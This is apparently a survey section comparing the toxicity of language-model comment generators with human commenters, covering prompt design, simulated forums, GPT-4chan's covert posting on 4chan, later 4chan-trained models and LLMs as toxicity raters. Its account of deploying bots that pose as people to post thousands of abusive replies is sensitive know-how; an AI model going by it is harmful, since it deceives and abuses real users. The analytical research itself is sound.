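### Ranking a reply against the user's own tweets

A flag rate for all users together doesn't show whether a model was harsher than the particular person it was imitating. Nudo and colleagues therefore ranked each generated reply against the 30 tweets in its prompt. If t is the reply's toxicity score and r₁ to r₃₀ are the scores of the tweets, the reply's percentile is

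P(t) = (number of tweets with rⱼ ≤ t) / 30

**Example: two replies with high percentiles**

Suppose 27 of a user's 30 tweets score 0.40 or less, and the other three score between 0.65 and 0.80. A generated reply that scores 0.45 is at least as toxic as 27 of the 30 tweets, which puts it at the 90th percentile, but it doesn't count as toxic because it is below 0.6. If another user's 30 tweets all score below 0.05, a reply that scores 0.06 is at the 100th percentile, although hardly any reader would object to it.

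Most models' replies tended to rank above the 50th percentile for toxicity. The Google models' percentiles were spread fairly evenly, apart from a sharp peak at the 100th. Nudo and colleagues concluded that nearly all the models were more toxic than the users they imitated.

Perfect imitation, however, would produce an even spread. If a reply's score came from the same distribution as the 30 tweets, the reply would be equally likely to land in any of 31 places, from below all the tweets to above all of them, so about 3% of replies would be at the 100th percentile. For the Google models, then, only the peak is a sign of exaggeration. Mistral's percentiles formed a rough bell shape, so its models wrote fewer very mild and fewer very harsh replies than the users did, by each user's own standards.

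The peak and the general upward shift are also hard to interpret without the same figures for people. People may well be ruder than usual when they answer political tweets, in which case their real replies would also tend to rank above the 50th percentile. Nudo and colleagues had already scored those replies and could have ranked them too, but they give percentiles only for the models. The flag rates are better evidence because they compare people and models on the same tweets.

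### Why the tweets might have raised toxicity

Nudo and colleagues call their explanation "generative exaggeration". They propose that a model picks up a user's most noticeable traits and overdoes them, and that the extra context can also weaken its safety training. The evidence for exaggeration is strong for emojis and hashtags. The rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in human ones, and some campaign hashtags were up to 10 to 15 times as common.

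For toxicity, the experiment can't isolate the cause, because the two prompts differ in several ways at once. At least four things could have made the second prompt's replies more toxic:

- The models may have copied abuse from the examples. If 5% of all tweets were toxic and they were spread evenly among users, 79% of the prompts would have contained at least one.
- The replies became more partisan. When DeepSeek imitated Republicans, the share of its replies that supported their side rose from about 45% to 95%. Partisan replies may be harsher even if none of the examples are abusive.
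- Some models may not have understood the first prompt. It described a user's politics with a number such as −0.64, and in one case the small DeepSeek model discussed the prompt instead of answering the tweet.
- The second prompt told the model that the tweets showed its personality and tone, and asked for a reply that fitted its profile. This could encourage a model to play up whatever makes the user distinctive.

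Nudo and colleagues believe the cause is the models' training rather than the design of the prompt. They argue that training to predict the next token gives extra weight to slogans and polarising phrases. But a model that used a hashtag ten times too often would fit its training text worse, so next-token training would correct the overuse. Later training on people's preferences, or the prompt itself, seems a more likely cause.

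A better test would keep the username, bio and most of the tweets, and replace only the toxic tweets with polite ones by the same user. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar control in simulated threads that start from posts on the Reddit forum r/politics. Each thread runs twice with the same random seed, once with a toxic prompt for one participant and once with a neutral one, so only the prompt can explain a difference.

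### A simulated forum with the toxicity in the wrong place

Nudo and colleagues studied single replies, while Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, simulated a whole forum modelled on the technology section of Voat, a now-closed site similar to Reddit. The simulated users all ran on Dolphin Mistral 24B, an "uncensored" model, whose developers have tried to remove its tendency to refuse. Each user had an age, an education level, interests, right-of-centre politics and one of three levels of toxicity. 80% of users had the lowest level, "absolutely no" toxicity, and only 5% were "moderately" toxic.

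Tomašević and colleagues ran the simulation 30 times, each for 30 simulated days, and compared the results with 30 real months on Voat. They scored toxicity with a classifier trained on ToxiGen, the collection of statements about minorities and other groups, so the scores aren't comparable with Perspective's.

| | Simulated forum | Real Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Mean toxicity of opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
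| Mean toxicity of comments | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Mean toxicity of everything | 0.143 | 0.119 |
| Opening posts in 30 days | 593 | 569 |
| Comments in 30 days | 904 | 733 |

The simulated forum's overall mean toxicity was 20% higher than the real forum's. Its comments were about 15% less toxic than the real ones, but its opening posts were nearly four times as toxic. These errors partly cancel out in the overall mean, which hides how large the error in the posts was and that the comments were not toxic enough.

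The overall result also depends on the number of comments per post, which was only about 1.3 on Voat. If posts and comments kept the same scores on a forum with ten comments per post, the overall mean would be 0.157 for the simulation and 0.175 for the real forum, so the same model would seem too mild. The two means would be equal at about three comments per post.

The row for comments matters most to someone building a comment generator, and in that row even an uncensored model was less toxic than people. The opening posts may have been so toxic because simulated users who shared an article also wrote a commentary on it, whereas many real posts on a link-sharing forum are probably little more than a headline. Tomašević and colleagues suggest that the personas, the prompts for opening posts and the choice of links all encouraged a confrontational start.

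They tested some of this in shorter runs of 10 days. Making the personas neutral reduced mean toxicity by 47%, but changing the temperature from 0.6 to 0.3 or 0.9 had no clear effect. However, these runs had about five active users a day instead of 37, and their mean toxicity before any change was 0.459, over three times that of the main simulation. The runs are good evidence that personas affect toxicity, but the size of the effect could be quite different in the larger forum.

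### Choosing a prompt because it matches people

The wording of a prompt can change toxicity even more than the personas did. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, which had language models play the users of a social network, used an uncensored version of SOLAR-10B. Before the main simulation, the researchers tried three prompts and compared the Perspective scores of the generated comments with those of real comments from PANDORA, a collection of Reddit comments by users whose personality traits are partly known.

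The last column of the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero if they are identical.

| What the prompt said about toxic language | Output scoring above 0.6 | Divergence from Reddit scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.03% | 1.37 |
| The user may use it | 27.43% | 0.57 |
| Decide whether to use it, based on personality and context | 8.12% | 0.07 |

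The same weights thus produced almost no toxic text or a great deal of it, depending on the prompt. The first row is the most surprising because the model was uncensored, so refusals alone can't explain its mild comments. This fits the earlier result that removing refusals from Gemma 2 2B hardly changed its flag rate. A model that doesn't refuse to insult people may still not do so unless something in the prompt suggests it.

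The researchers chose the third prompt because its scores were closest to the human ones. The close match therefore shows that tuning a prompt can make a model look about as toxic as Reddit, but not that the model would match Reddit without tuning. Half of the simulation's topics were potentially contentious, such as abortion and immigration, while the Reddit comments came from general use of the site. If people are more toxic than usual on those topics, a model that matches their general average is less toxic than people discussing the same topics.

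The relationship between personality and toxicity is a more independent check, because the researchers didn't choose the prompt to match it. They used Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and run from −1 to 1. More agreeable people tended to be less toxic on Reddit, with a correlation of −0.18, and the pattern was stronger among simulated users, at −0.32. The correlations for conscientiousness and neuroticism were also stronger in the simulation.

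This has a simpler explanation than the exaggeration that Nudo and colleagues describe, which it resembles. The prompt included each simulated user's personality and an instruction to take it into account. Real people's personality scores come from imperfect tests, which makes any correlation with behaviour look weaker than it is.

### Anger and joy on r/science

*Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the idea that prompted models write mild comments. The researchers gave Gemini 1.0 Pro a thread from the heavily moderated forum r/science, along with earlier comments by one of its participants, and asked it to write that person's next comment or fill in a missing one. Using an emotion classifier, they concluded that the model overstated anger and understated joy.

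Their statistics indicate the opposite, that Gemini's comments in the fill-in task were less angry and more joyful than the human ones. They define the difference as the human value minus the model's value, so a positive difference means that people showed more of the emotion. The test statistic was about +43 for anger and −30 for joy.

Their formality result supports this reading. Formality and joy have the same pattern of significant results in that task, and Jain and colleagues correctly conclude from the formality result that the model was more formal than people. Unless they calculated the emotions differently from formality, they interpreted the emotion results backwards, and the study agrees with the others. In any case, anger is only loosely related to toxicity, since a comment can be angry about a scientific fraud without being rude to anyone.

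### Whether readers can tell

Readers might notice if prompted models are too polite. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people pairs of Reddit threads about the same post. One thread was real, and GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B had written every comment in the other. The two threads had the same structure and comments of roughly the same length. The researchers prompted the models to behave like Reddit users but gave them no example comments.

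Participants identified the human thread 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were right 66% of the time when the other thread came from GPT-4o and 56% when it came from Llama 3. Pagan and colleagues' classifier did considerably better on single replies, even though people had the easier task of choosing between two whole threads.

Bouleimen and colleagues asked participants how they had decided, and analysed the answers of the 58 who did best. About one in seven mentioned excessive politeness, and about one in eight mentioned missing profanity or other emotional language. More mentioned style in general, such as text that seemed too polished. The lack of abuse was therefore a clue but not the main one, and it probably mattered less because the posts were about topics such as food, technology, health and sport. A complete lack of insults might be easier to spot in a thread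 about immigration.

The experiment included no toxicity scores. However, Bouleimen and colleagues, who include Pagan, cite an earlier version of Pagan's study as showing that models, especially those built as assistants, use considerably less toxic language than people. That study's ranking of features did not show whether models or people were more toxic, so the citation fills this gap, at least for models in general.

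### The pattern, and the models behind it

The models were usually milder than people when the prompt included no example comments and didn't mention toxic language. This was true of all six models in Nudo and colleagues' experiment and of the uncensored SOLAR-10B. The participants' remarks about GPT-4o and Llama 3 suggest the same. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes a related tendency in simulated discussions, where models trained to be helpful and harmless often drift towards agreement when real users would keep arguing.

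Examples, permission or a persona in the prompt can remove this mildness, and the resulting comments may be less toxic than human ones, about as toxic or more toxic. The effect also depends on the model, since the same 30 tweets raised the toxicity rate of Google's models above the human rate but had less effect on the others.

The r/news models matched human toxicity without any instruction about how rude to be, which suggests that fine-tuning taught them how people react to different stories. With SOLAR-10B, the researchers had to find a prompt that produced the right amount of toxicity. A prompt chosen for its overall match may also fail on individual subjects, as the Voat simulation did with posts and comments. To compare prompting and fine-tuning directly, someone could give a model 30 r/news comments in its prompt, fine-tune a copy on the full dataset, and have both comment on the same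 articles.

Prompted models also seem to vary less than people. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares YouTube comments by 35 models with human ones, and found that the human comments were the most varied in meaning, wording and tone. Combining several models increased variety, but changing the sampling settings of a single model made little difference. Less variety could lower a model's flag rate even if its mean score matched the human one, because fewer comments would have extreme scores. Tripto and colleagues can't show whether this happens, because they removed toxic comments from the human data.

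Toxicity may also be spread differently among simulated users than among human ones. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examines Chirper.ai, a social network on which every user is a language model. As on human networks, most toxic posts came from moderately toxic users, not a few extreme ones. But toxic users were less likely to interact mainly with each other. The coefficient for this tendency, which is zero when users mix regardless of toxicity, was 0.064 on Chirper.ai and 0.125 on a human network. A simulation could therefore match the average toxicity of a human network but not which users are exposed to it.

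All the toxicity comparisons with people in this section use models from 2023 to 2025. Even Jain and colleagues' paper, which appeared in August 2026, tested a model from 2023. Newer models might be milder because of better safety training, or more toxic because they are better at imitating the users in their prompts. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (November 2026) still describes simulated users as "recognizably unhuman" at best, which could mean too polite or too rude. Repeating Nudo and colleagues' experiment with a current model would be fairly cheap, but their classifier, Perspective, closes at the end of December 2026, so there is little time left to repeat it with the same one.

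## Comment generators and chatbots released to the public

In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher who makes YouTube videos, announced that bots running on a fine-tuned model, GPT-4chan, had been posting among real people on 4chan. He also published the model for anyone to download. Some people described it as being as vile as the posts it was trained on, while Kilcher said its posts were milder than most of 4chan, but neither claim was based on a measurement.

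### How Kilcher built and ran GPT-4chan

Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, on a public collection of 134.5 million posts from /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. The posts covered three and a half years up to 2019. GPT-J had no safety training for fine-tuning to weaken. Kilcher kept the board's thread structure in the training text so the model could reply to earlier posts. Boing Boing (2022) quotes Kilcher's documentation, which gives the model's intended use as "to reproduce text according to the distribution of its input data". This goal fits the sense of "reproduction" used here, whether or not the model achieved it.

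The first bot posted through a connection that made it appear to be in the Seychelles, so /pol/ showed that country's flag next to its posts. According to Input, it wrote about 1,500 posts in its first 24 hours, roughly one a minute. On the second day, Kilcher ran nine more bots alongside it. The Next Web reports that they posted more than 15,000 replies that day, over 10% of all posts on the board. After some changes, Kilcher ran the bots for one more day, which brought the total to over 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads.

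Users soon noticed that someone from the Seychelles was posting everywhere at all hours, and started threads to work out who it was. Some suspected a bot, while others suspected a government agent or a team. One user argued that the poster must be human because it had mentioned its "wife".

The clearest clue that bots were posting was the large number of blank replies. People on /pol/ often post a picture without any text, but the bots couldn't post pictures. In the dataset, 2.3% of posts have no text. If the model had learned to leave the same share blank, a bot writing 1,500 posts a day would have produced about 35 empty ones. Imitating the text accurately would then have exposed the bot, because the training data didn't include the pictures.

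None of these clues involves tone, whereas some participants in Bouleimen and colleagues' experiment recognised prompted models by their excessive politeness. GPT-4chan's tone was therefore probably not far from the board's, but users could easily have overlooked a moderate difference, since nobody reading a few dozen posts would notice whether 30% or 40% of them were toxic.

### Whether GPT-4chan was as toxic as the board

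Nobody seems to have published a comparison of toxicity scores for GPT-4chan's posts and the board's human posts. Half of the comparison has existed since before the model did. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports Perspective scores for every post with text:

| Perspective attribute | Share of /pol/ posts scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | 37% |
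| Inflammatory | 36% |
| Insult | 35% |
| Profanity | 33% |
| Obscene | 30% |
| Severe toxicity | 27% |
| Spam | 16% |

Without matching figures for the model, people relied on impressions, and Kilcher's own comments conflict. In the video, Kilcher said that the model "perfectly encapsulated" the offensiveness of most posts on /pol/, which suggests that it was about as offensive as the board. But in Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* (2022), Kilcher called the bots' posts "by far the mildest, most timid content you'll find on 4chan", which would mean that they were less offensive than the human ones.

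The only estimate of the share of the bots' posts that were toxic comes from Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont. Posting as KCramer in *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, Cramer described four trials of the public demo using harmless tweets. One trial produced a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Three of the four went "off the rails", so Cramer guessed that perhaps 20,000 of the bots' 30,000 posts were toxic.

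Two thirds is far above the board's 37%, but these trials can't show that the model amplified its source. There were only four, and the demo could return several posts at once, so a trial looked bad if any one of them was toxic. If each trial had shown three posts, each with a 37% chance of being toxic, about 75% of trials would have contained at least one toxic post (1 − 0.63³ ≈ 0.75), which matches the three out of four that Cramer saw. Cramer also counted conspiracy theories, which can get a low Perspective score if they are politely worded.

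Other people's trials are also weak evidence of how often the model was toxic, because people are more likely to share surprising or shocking results. In replies to ykilcher's Reddit announcement, *This is the worst AI ever*, several users reported typing "hi" or "hello" and getting racist rants or white nationalism. Another typed "The meaning of life" and got encouraging advice about finding happiness.

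A proper comparison may still be possible. Kilcher logged the bots' exchanges with users and offered the data to researchers, according to Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient (2022). With 30,000 posts, a flag rate near 37% would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, even allowing for some similarity between posts in the same thread. The human baseline should come from the same threads, since /pol/ may have changed after 2019. It should include only posts written before a bot joined the thread, since later ones might be responses to the bots, including insults aimed at them.

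*Raiders of the Lost Kek* leaves out posts without text, so counting the bots' blank posts as harmless would make the bots look less toxic than they were.

Kilcher might have made this comparison in a paper. Kurenkov reports that the project began with plans for one that would use the bots as a sort of Turing test, but that Kilcher abandoned the idea at some point.

### The dispute over deployment and access

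Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, objected to exposing people, many of them probably teenagers, to tens of thousands of abusive posts without their knowledge, which no research ethics board would have approved. Oakden-Rayner saw nothing wrong with training a model on 4chan and testing it, but wanted Hugging Face, the site that hosted the model, to give access only to researchers who registered and described their plans, as medical researchers do for sensitive data.

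Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University made a similar distinction in a public statement (Liang and Reich, 2022). They accept that there can be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, but condemn Kilcher for deceptively posting the model's output. By 5 July, 360 people had signed the statement, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Antonis Papasavva, the first author of the paper on the dataset.

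Hugging Face changed its position within days. At first it kept the model available, provided that Kilcher's documentation and video warned about its limitations and visitors couldn't run it on the site. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but thought the model might help researchers study such forums and the weaknesses of existing tests. On 7 June, the company introduced a system for restricting access, and soon afterwards it blocked all downloads. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

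Kilcher called the project a prank and offered several defences:

- Users of /pol/ expect both bots and abuse, so more posts in the same style changed nothing for them.
- Critics had not identified any actual harm, or any likely harm that GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words couldn't also cause.
- The model was hard to aim at a particular target and tended to "misbehave in odd ways".
- The code for the bots, which Kilcher considered the difficult part, remained private.

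The first defence assumes that the bots wrote like everyone else, which can't be checked without the missing measurement. Even if they did, they would have raised the number of toxic posts. If bots with the same flag rate as people write a tenth of all posts, the board's flag rate stays the same, but there are 11% more toxic posts than people alone would have written. Whether that harms anyone who has chosen to read /pol/ is a separate question. Roman Ring, a research engineer at DeepMind, thought that the bots had reinforced opinions on the board and might have pushed somebody "over the edge". Nobody has produced evidence that they did, but nobody surveyed the board's users, so the lack of a known victim isn't strong evidence that there was none.

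Kurenkov's reply to the last defence is stronger. Kilcher had published the trained model, code for running it on a server and a general explanation of how to build it, which save a would-be abuser much of the work. GPT-J was already available, but it needed further training before it would reliably write like /pol/.

Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, points out that Kilcher combined a free model with a free dataset, both already public, and asks whether their makers share the responsibility. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, when the company's system for restricting access wasn't ready. In The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile with entirely predictable results* (2022), Kilcher conceded that time might have been better spent on a project with a more positive outcome for the community.

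### What a live forum reveals and what it hides

Running the bots on a real board showed things that scoring their posts would have missed. Ten bots could write a tenth of a busy board's posts, and users took about two days to become fairly sure that the first one was a bot. *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'* (Mellor, 2022) describes how users went on accusing one another of being bots after Kilcher switched the bots off. A bot could cause this suspicion even if all its posts scored close to zero for toxicity.

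Users can also change what a public system writes. Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours, after users had taught it to repeat racist statements. A laboratory test with fixed prompts would not have included users trying to corrupt the chatbot.

A live forum is a poor place to measure how toxic a generator is. The topics change from day to day, people respond to the bots, and nobody can rerun the same threads without them. The forum's overall toxicity also shows little about the bots. If bots wrote 10% of the posts on /pol/ and had a flag rate of 50%, compared with 37% for people, the board's rate would rise only from 37% to 38.3%, and a change in the news could easily hide that increase. In a laboratory, researchers can send identical posts to several models, control the settings and collect enough replies to measure small differences.

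### Two public chatbots answering 4chan and Reddit

In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) tested two chatbots that anyone could download. Both were first trained on a large collection of Reddit conversations. The smaller, a version of BlenderBot with about 90 million parameters, was then trained on conversations meant to make it engaging, knowledgeable and empathetic. The larger, TwitterBot, has over 700 million parameters and was then trained on tweets.

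The researchers sampled a million posts from /pol/ and a million from four Reddit forums, keeping only those of 5 to 20 words, and had each chatbot reply. They scored posts and replies with Perspective and counted a text as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more.

They report toxic replies as shares of all exchanges. On /pol/, for example, 3.17% of BlenderBot's exchanges combined a toxic post with a toxic reply, and 5.21% combined a harmless post with a toxic reply. It would be easy to conclude that harmless posts were more likely to provoke abuse, but there were also far more of them. Dividing by the number of posts of each kind gives the rates below:

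| Source of posts | Toxic share of the human posts | BlenderBot, after a toxic post | BlenderBot, after a harmless post | TwitterBot, after a toxic post | TwitterBot, after a harmless post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan /pol/ | 28.2% | 11.3% | 7.3% | 15.3% | 3.7% |
| r/politics | 16.0% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 13.1% | 1.7% |
| r/worldnews | 16.6% | 5.0% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 1.4% |
| r/funny | 18.1% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 9.3% | 1.3% |
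| r/movies | 12.9% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 8.1% | 1.0% |

A toxic post was thus more likely to draw a toxic reply in every case. On Reddit, it was roughly six to eight times as likely. The ratio was low only for BlenderBot on /pol/, at about 1.6.

Si and colleagues found that many of the harmless /pol/ posts that BlenderBot answered with abuse were questions, and that many concerned race, gender or politics. Some were generic questions containing a rare word, and the researchers suggest that this word led the model to produce fairly random tokens, some of them offensive. Some posts may also have been wrongly labeled harmless, because Perspective could give a low score to a calmly worded racist question. In those cases, the chatbot was responding to hostility that the classifier had failed to detect.

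Both chatbots' replies were toxic much less often than the human posts they answered. On /pol/, 28.2% of the human posts were toxic, compared with 8.4% of BlenderBot's replies and 7.0% of TwitterBot's. On r/politics, 16.0% of the human posts were toxic, compared with 2.0% of BlenderBot's replies and 3.6% of TwitterBot's. The Reddit posts came from the same published collection as the chatbots' early training data, so the chatbots appear to be less toxic than that source.

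The comparison isn't exact, because the human figures are for the posts the chatbots answered, not for human replies to them. At least three other things could have lowered the chatbots' rates. Their later training used different text, which in BlenderBot's case was chosen to be pleasant. The researchers generated replies with beam search, which had reduced toxicity in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment. They also set a minimum length of ten tokens, which rules out the shortest insults.

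None of this applies in the same way to GPT-4chan, which was last trained on text from /pol/. The chatbots' figure of 7% to 8% comes from models trained on other text and responding to the board's posts, so it is not a valid estimate for a model trained to imitate those posts.

On the Reddit forums, TwitterBot, the larger chatbot, gave toxic replies about twice as often as BlenderBot overall. On /pol/, however, BlenderBot was slightly more toxic overall and nearly twice as likely to answer a harmless post with abuse. TwitterBot distinguished more sharply between hostile and harmless /pol/ posts, which fits Rae and colleagues' finding that larger models follow the tone of a prompt more closely.

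But the difference in toxicity may have nothing to do with model size. Si and colleagues suggest that TwitterBot picked up offensive language from tweets, and the two chatbots' later training data differed too much to isolate the effect of size. Fine-tuning two sizes of the same model on the same conversations would show whether size matters.

### Later models trained on 4chan

At least two developers have published successors to GPT-4chan, both built on newer and more capable models. One of them, v2ray, released a series called GPT4chan, with an 8-billion-parameter model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 and a 24-billion-parameter model built on the base version of Mistral Small. Featherless' *GPT4chan-24B* (2025) dates the larger model to 4 February 2025.

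Despite their name, the models in *GPT4chan Series Release* were trained on different data from the 2022 model. The developer, v2ray, describes a dataset of posts mostly from 2023, taken from a selection of boards that excludes /pol/. v2ray considers 4chan a good source because of its "coherent replies and nice topics". If the new models prove milder than the 2022 one, the choice of boards would be the first explanation to check.

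In *GPT4chan 8B*, v2ray reports 4,000 training steps with 64 examples each, or about five passes through the data. That implies roughly 51,000 separate examples, far fewer than GPT-4chan's 3.3 million threads. The announcement advises people to moderate the models' output before posting it online but includes no toxicity scores.

The other successor, frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, is a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on more than two million threads from a cleaned copy of the /pol/ dataset, the same source used for GPT-4chan. Its developers say it consistently reproduces the board's tone, slang and topics. They also acknowledge that many /pol/ threads are about pictures the model never saw, a problem related to GPT-4chan's blank posts. Training on conversations that don't make sense without those pictures probably makes the model's own threads less coherent.

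The developers restrict downloads to researchers, institutions and safety teams whose identity they can verify. Their licence bans posting the output in public or sending it to anyone who hasn't agreed to receive it, which would have ruled out Kilcher's experiment. But they also link to a website where people can try the model.

They tested Yotsuba on 14 benchmarks, three of them for safety and bias. The table shows those three and three others, all on a scale from 0 to 100:

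| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen 2.5 7B | Yotsuba |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of academic and professional subjects | 74.3 | 72.4 |
| Minerva Math | Solving mathematical problems | 36.3 | 27.8 |
| TruthfulQA | Preferring true answers to common misconceptions | 56.3 | 48.5 |
| BBQ | Answering questions without relying on stereotypes | 49.3 | 47.5 |
| CrowS-Pairs | How often the model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences | 66.5 | 68.9 |
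| Ethics | Judging whether everyday actions are wrong | 63.5 | 64.7 |

The bias scores got slightly worse and the ethics score slightly better. These changes are surprisingly small for a model trained on two million threads from a board known for racism. But none of the three tests has the model write a comment, so the scores don't show whether Yotsuba is almost as polite as Qwen. A model can correctly label an action as wrong and still write abuse when the text before it looks like a /pol/ thread. The developers published no toxicity scores, so it is unknown whether Yotsuba's posts are as toxic as the ones it was trained on.

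### Whether 4chan makes a model more truthful

Kilcher based one claim on a benchmark result. GPT-4chan scored slightly better than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, and he said in the video that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model". Delangue cited the result as one reason for keeping the model online.

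By contrast, Yotsuba scored 7.8 points lower than Qwen. Yotsuba's developers think that exposure to conspiracy theories and satire made the model worse at choosing facts.

Kurenkov's explanation of GPT-4chan's improvement could account for both results. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-J, GPT-3 and GPT-4chan all did worse than random guessing because they had learned the misconceptions. Fine-tuning on something else may have made GPT-J forget some of these misconceptions and answer more randomly, which would improve its score. The same change would lower the score of a model that started above chance. To use invented numbers, if guessing scored 40 and fine-tuning moved each model halfway towards that score, a model at 30 would rise to 35 and a model at 56 would fall to 48.

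GPT-4chan also improved when it had to write its own answers, but TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it contains nothing false. An irrelevant reply can therefore pass, and a model imitating /pol/ may give many of them. Vee thinks Kilcher had a good point about the test's weakness. Kurenkov agrees that the score means little, but had not seen Kilcher present it as a criticism of the test. The Next Web and Mellor, however, both report that Kilcher acknowledged the test's shortcomings.

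The idea that conspiracy theories caused Yotsuba's fall has less support. Its mathematics score dropped even further, by 8.5 points, although /pol/ does not contain much false mathematics. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with models fine-tuned on the same amount of Reddit text. Truthfulness fell by similar amounts in both, and further training on Moltbook lowered it more. Social media text in general may therefore be enough to lower a modern model's score. To find out whether /pol/ lowers it further, Yotsuba's developers could train another copy of Qwen on an equally large set of Reddit threads and run the same test.

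## How far the answer depends on the scoring tool

The choice of measure can change which of two models looks more toxic. *Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation* (2023) compares a model fine-tuned on r/Incels with one fine-tuned on r/ForeverAlone. r/Incels was a forum for self-described involuntary celibates that Reddit banned in 2017, and r/ForeverAlone is a forum for people who have spent most of their lives single. The researchers scored both models' output with Detoxify and with a lexicon of misogynistic language that subject experts compiled.

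| Measure | r/Incels model | r/ForeverAlone model |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case Detoxify score, from 0 to 100 | 35.05 | 76.71 |
| Detoxify flag rate | 12.03% | 9.08% |
| Score on the expert lexicon | 9.40 | 5.50 |

The r/ForeverAlone model looks more than twice as toxic as the r/Incels model by Detoxify's worst-case score, but the r/Incels model looks worse by both the lexicon and Detoxify's flag rate. The reversal therefore comes from how the researchers summarised Detoxify's scores, so it is weak evidence for their argument against general toxicity classifiers.

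A worst-case score and a flag rate can rank two models differently if one model's toxic texts are concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose two models each write ten texts for each of ten prompts. The first writes 12 toxic texts, all for the same two prompts, and the second writes nine, each for a different prompt. The first model has the higher flag rate, 12% compared with 9%, but its worst text is toxic for only two prompts, compared with nine for the second model.

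Classifiers and lexicons can also disagree about text that people wrote. *The Evolution of the Manosphere Across the Web* (2020) found that the Red Pill community had toxicity scores similar to those of Men Going Their Own Way, one of the most toxic groups. On a misogyny lexicon, however, the community scored about the same as men's rights activists, who were much less toxic.

### Language models as raters

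Because Perspective is closing, more researchers will probably ask language models to label toxicity. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested this on 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments, a collection of news-site comments used to train some versions of Detoxify. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its crowd raters had called it toxic, which was true of 7.6% of comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% of the same 1.25 million comments, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of a smaller sample.

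On that sample, Haiku and the crowd agreed about 80% of the time. This sounds good until one notices that calling every comment harmless would have agreed with the crowd 92.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For Haiku, pₑ was about 73.5% and kappa was 0.24. Sonnet's kappa was 0.23, while a single crowd rater, compared with the other raters, scored 0.43. Only about 22% of the comments Haiku flagged were toxic by the crowd's vote.

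Using the crowd's labels for human comments and Haiku's for a model's comments would make toxicity appear to triple, even if the two sets were identical.

The main finding is that language models mistake addressing someone as "you" for toxicity. Haiku called the sentence "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". The table shows how often each rater flagged comments that the crowd considered harmless, with "your" and similar words counted as "you":

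| Rater | No "you" | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Single crowd rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Haiku | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Sonnet | 16.5% | 51.5% |

All seven language models in the study had this bias, though only two, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, were commercial. Rewriting "you" in the third person lowered the Claude models' flag rates, so the word itself causes some of the errors.

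**Example: harmless comments that look toxic**

Suppose that no comment in a forum is toxic, whether a person or a model wrote it. Suppose also that one in ten human comments and three in ten of the model's contain "you" at least four times, and that all the other comments don't contain it. At the rates in the table, Haiku would flag about 16% of the human comments and 24% of the model's, so the model would appear to amplify toxicity by half. Detoxify would flag about 3% and 4%.

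Giving a language model the comment being answered did not reduce its misreading of "you", which Yue and Vance measured through reply depth. Replies deeper in a thread contain "you" more often, so toxicity rises with depth in Haiku's scores, while it falls slightly in the crowd's labels. Among replies, Haiku's estimate of the change in toxicity per level was too high by 1.29 percentage points when it was given each comment alone, and by 1.59 when it was also given the parent comment.

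Context affected people's ratings very differently. Other researchers showed raters about 9,900 of the replies with their parent comments. These raters called 1.2% of the replies toxic, while the original raters, who saw the same replies alone, called 7.2% toxic. The human baseline for a comment generator therefore also depends on what the raters see.

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) are more positive about language models as raters. They asked GPT models what percentage of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic, and compared the answers with the votes of at least 50 members of that group. One answer from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five human votes.

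The two results are compatible. Amin and colleagues measured the error on each of only 120 comments, whereas a small bias towards "you" matters most when comparing two large sets of comments that use the word at different rates. Both studies also show that extra reasoning can make the labels worse. With extended thinking, Haiku's error on reply depth grew from 1.24 to 2.07 points per level.

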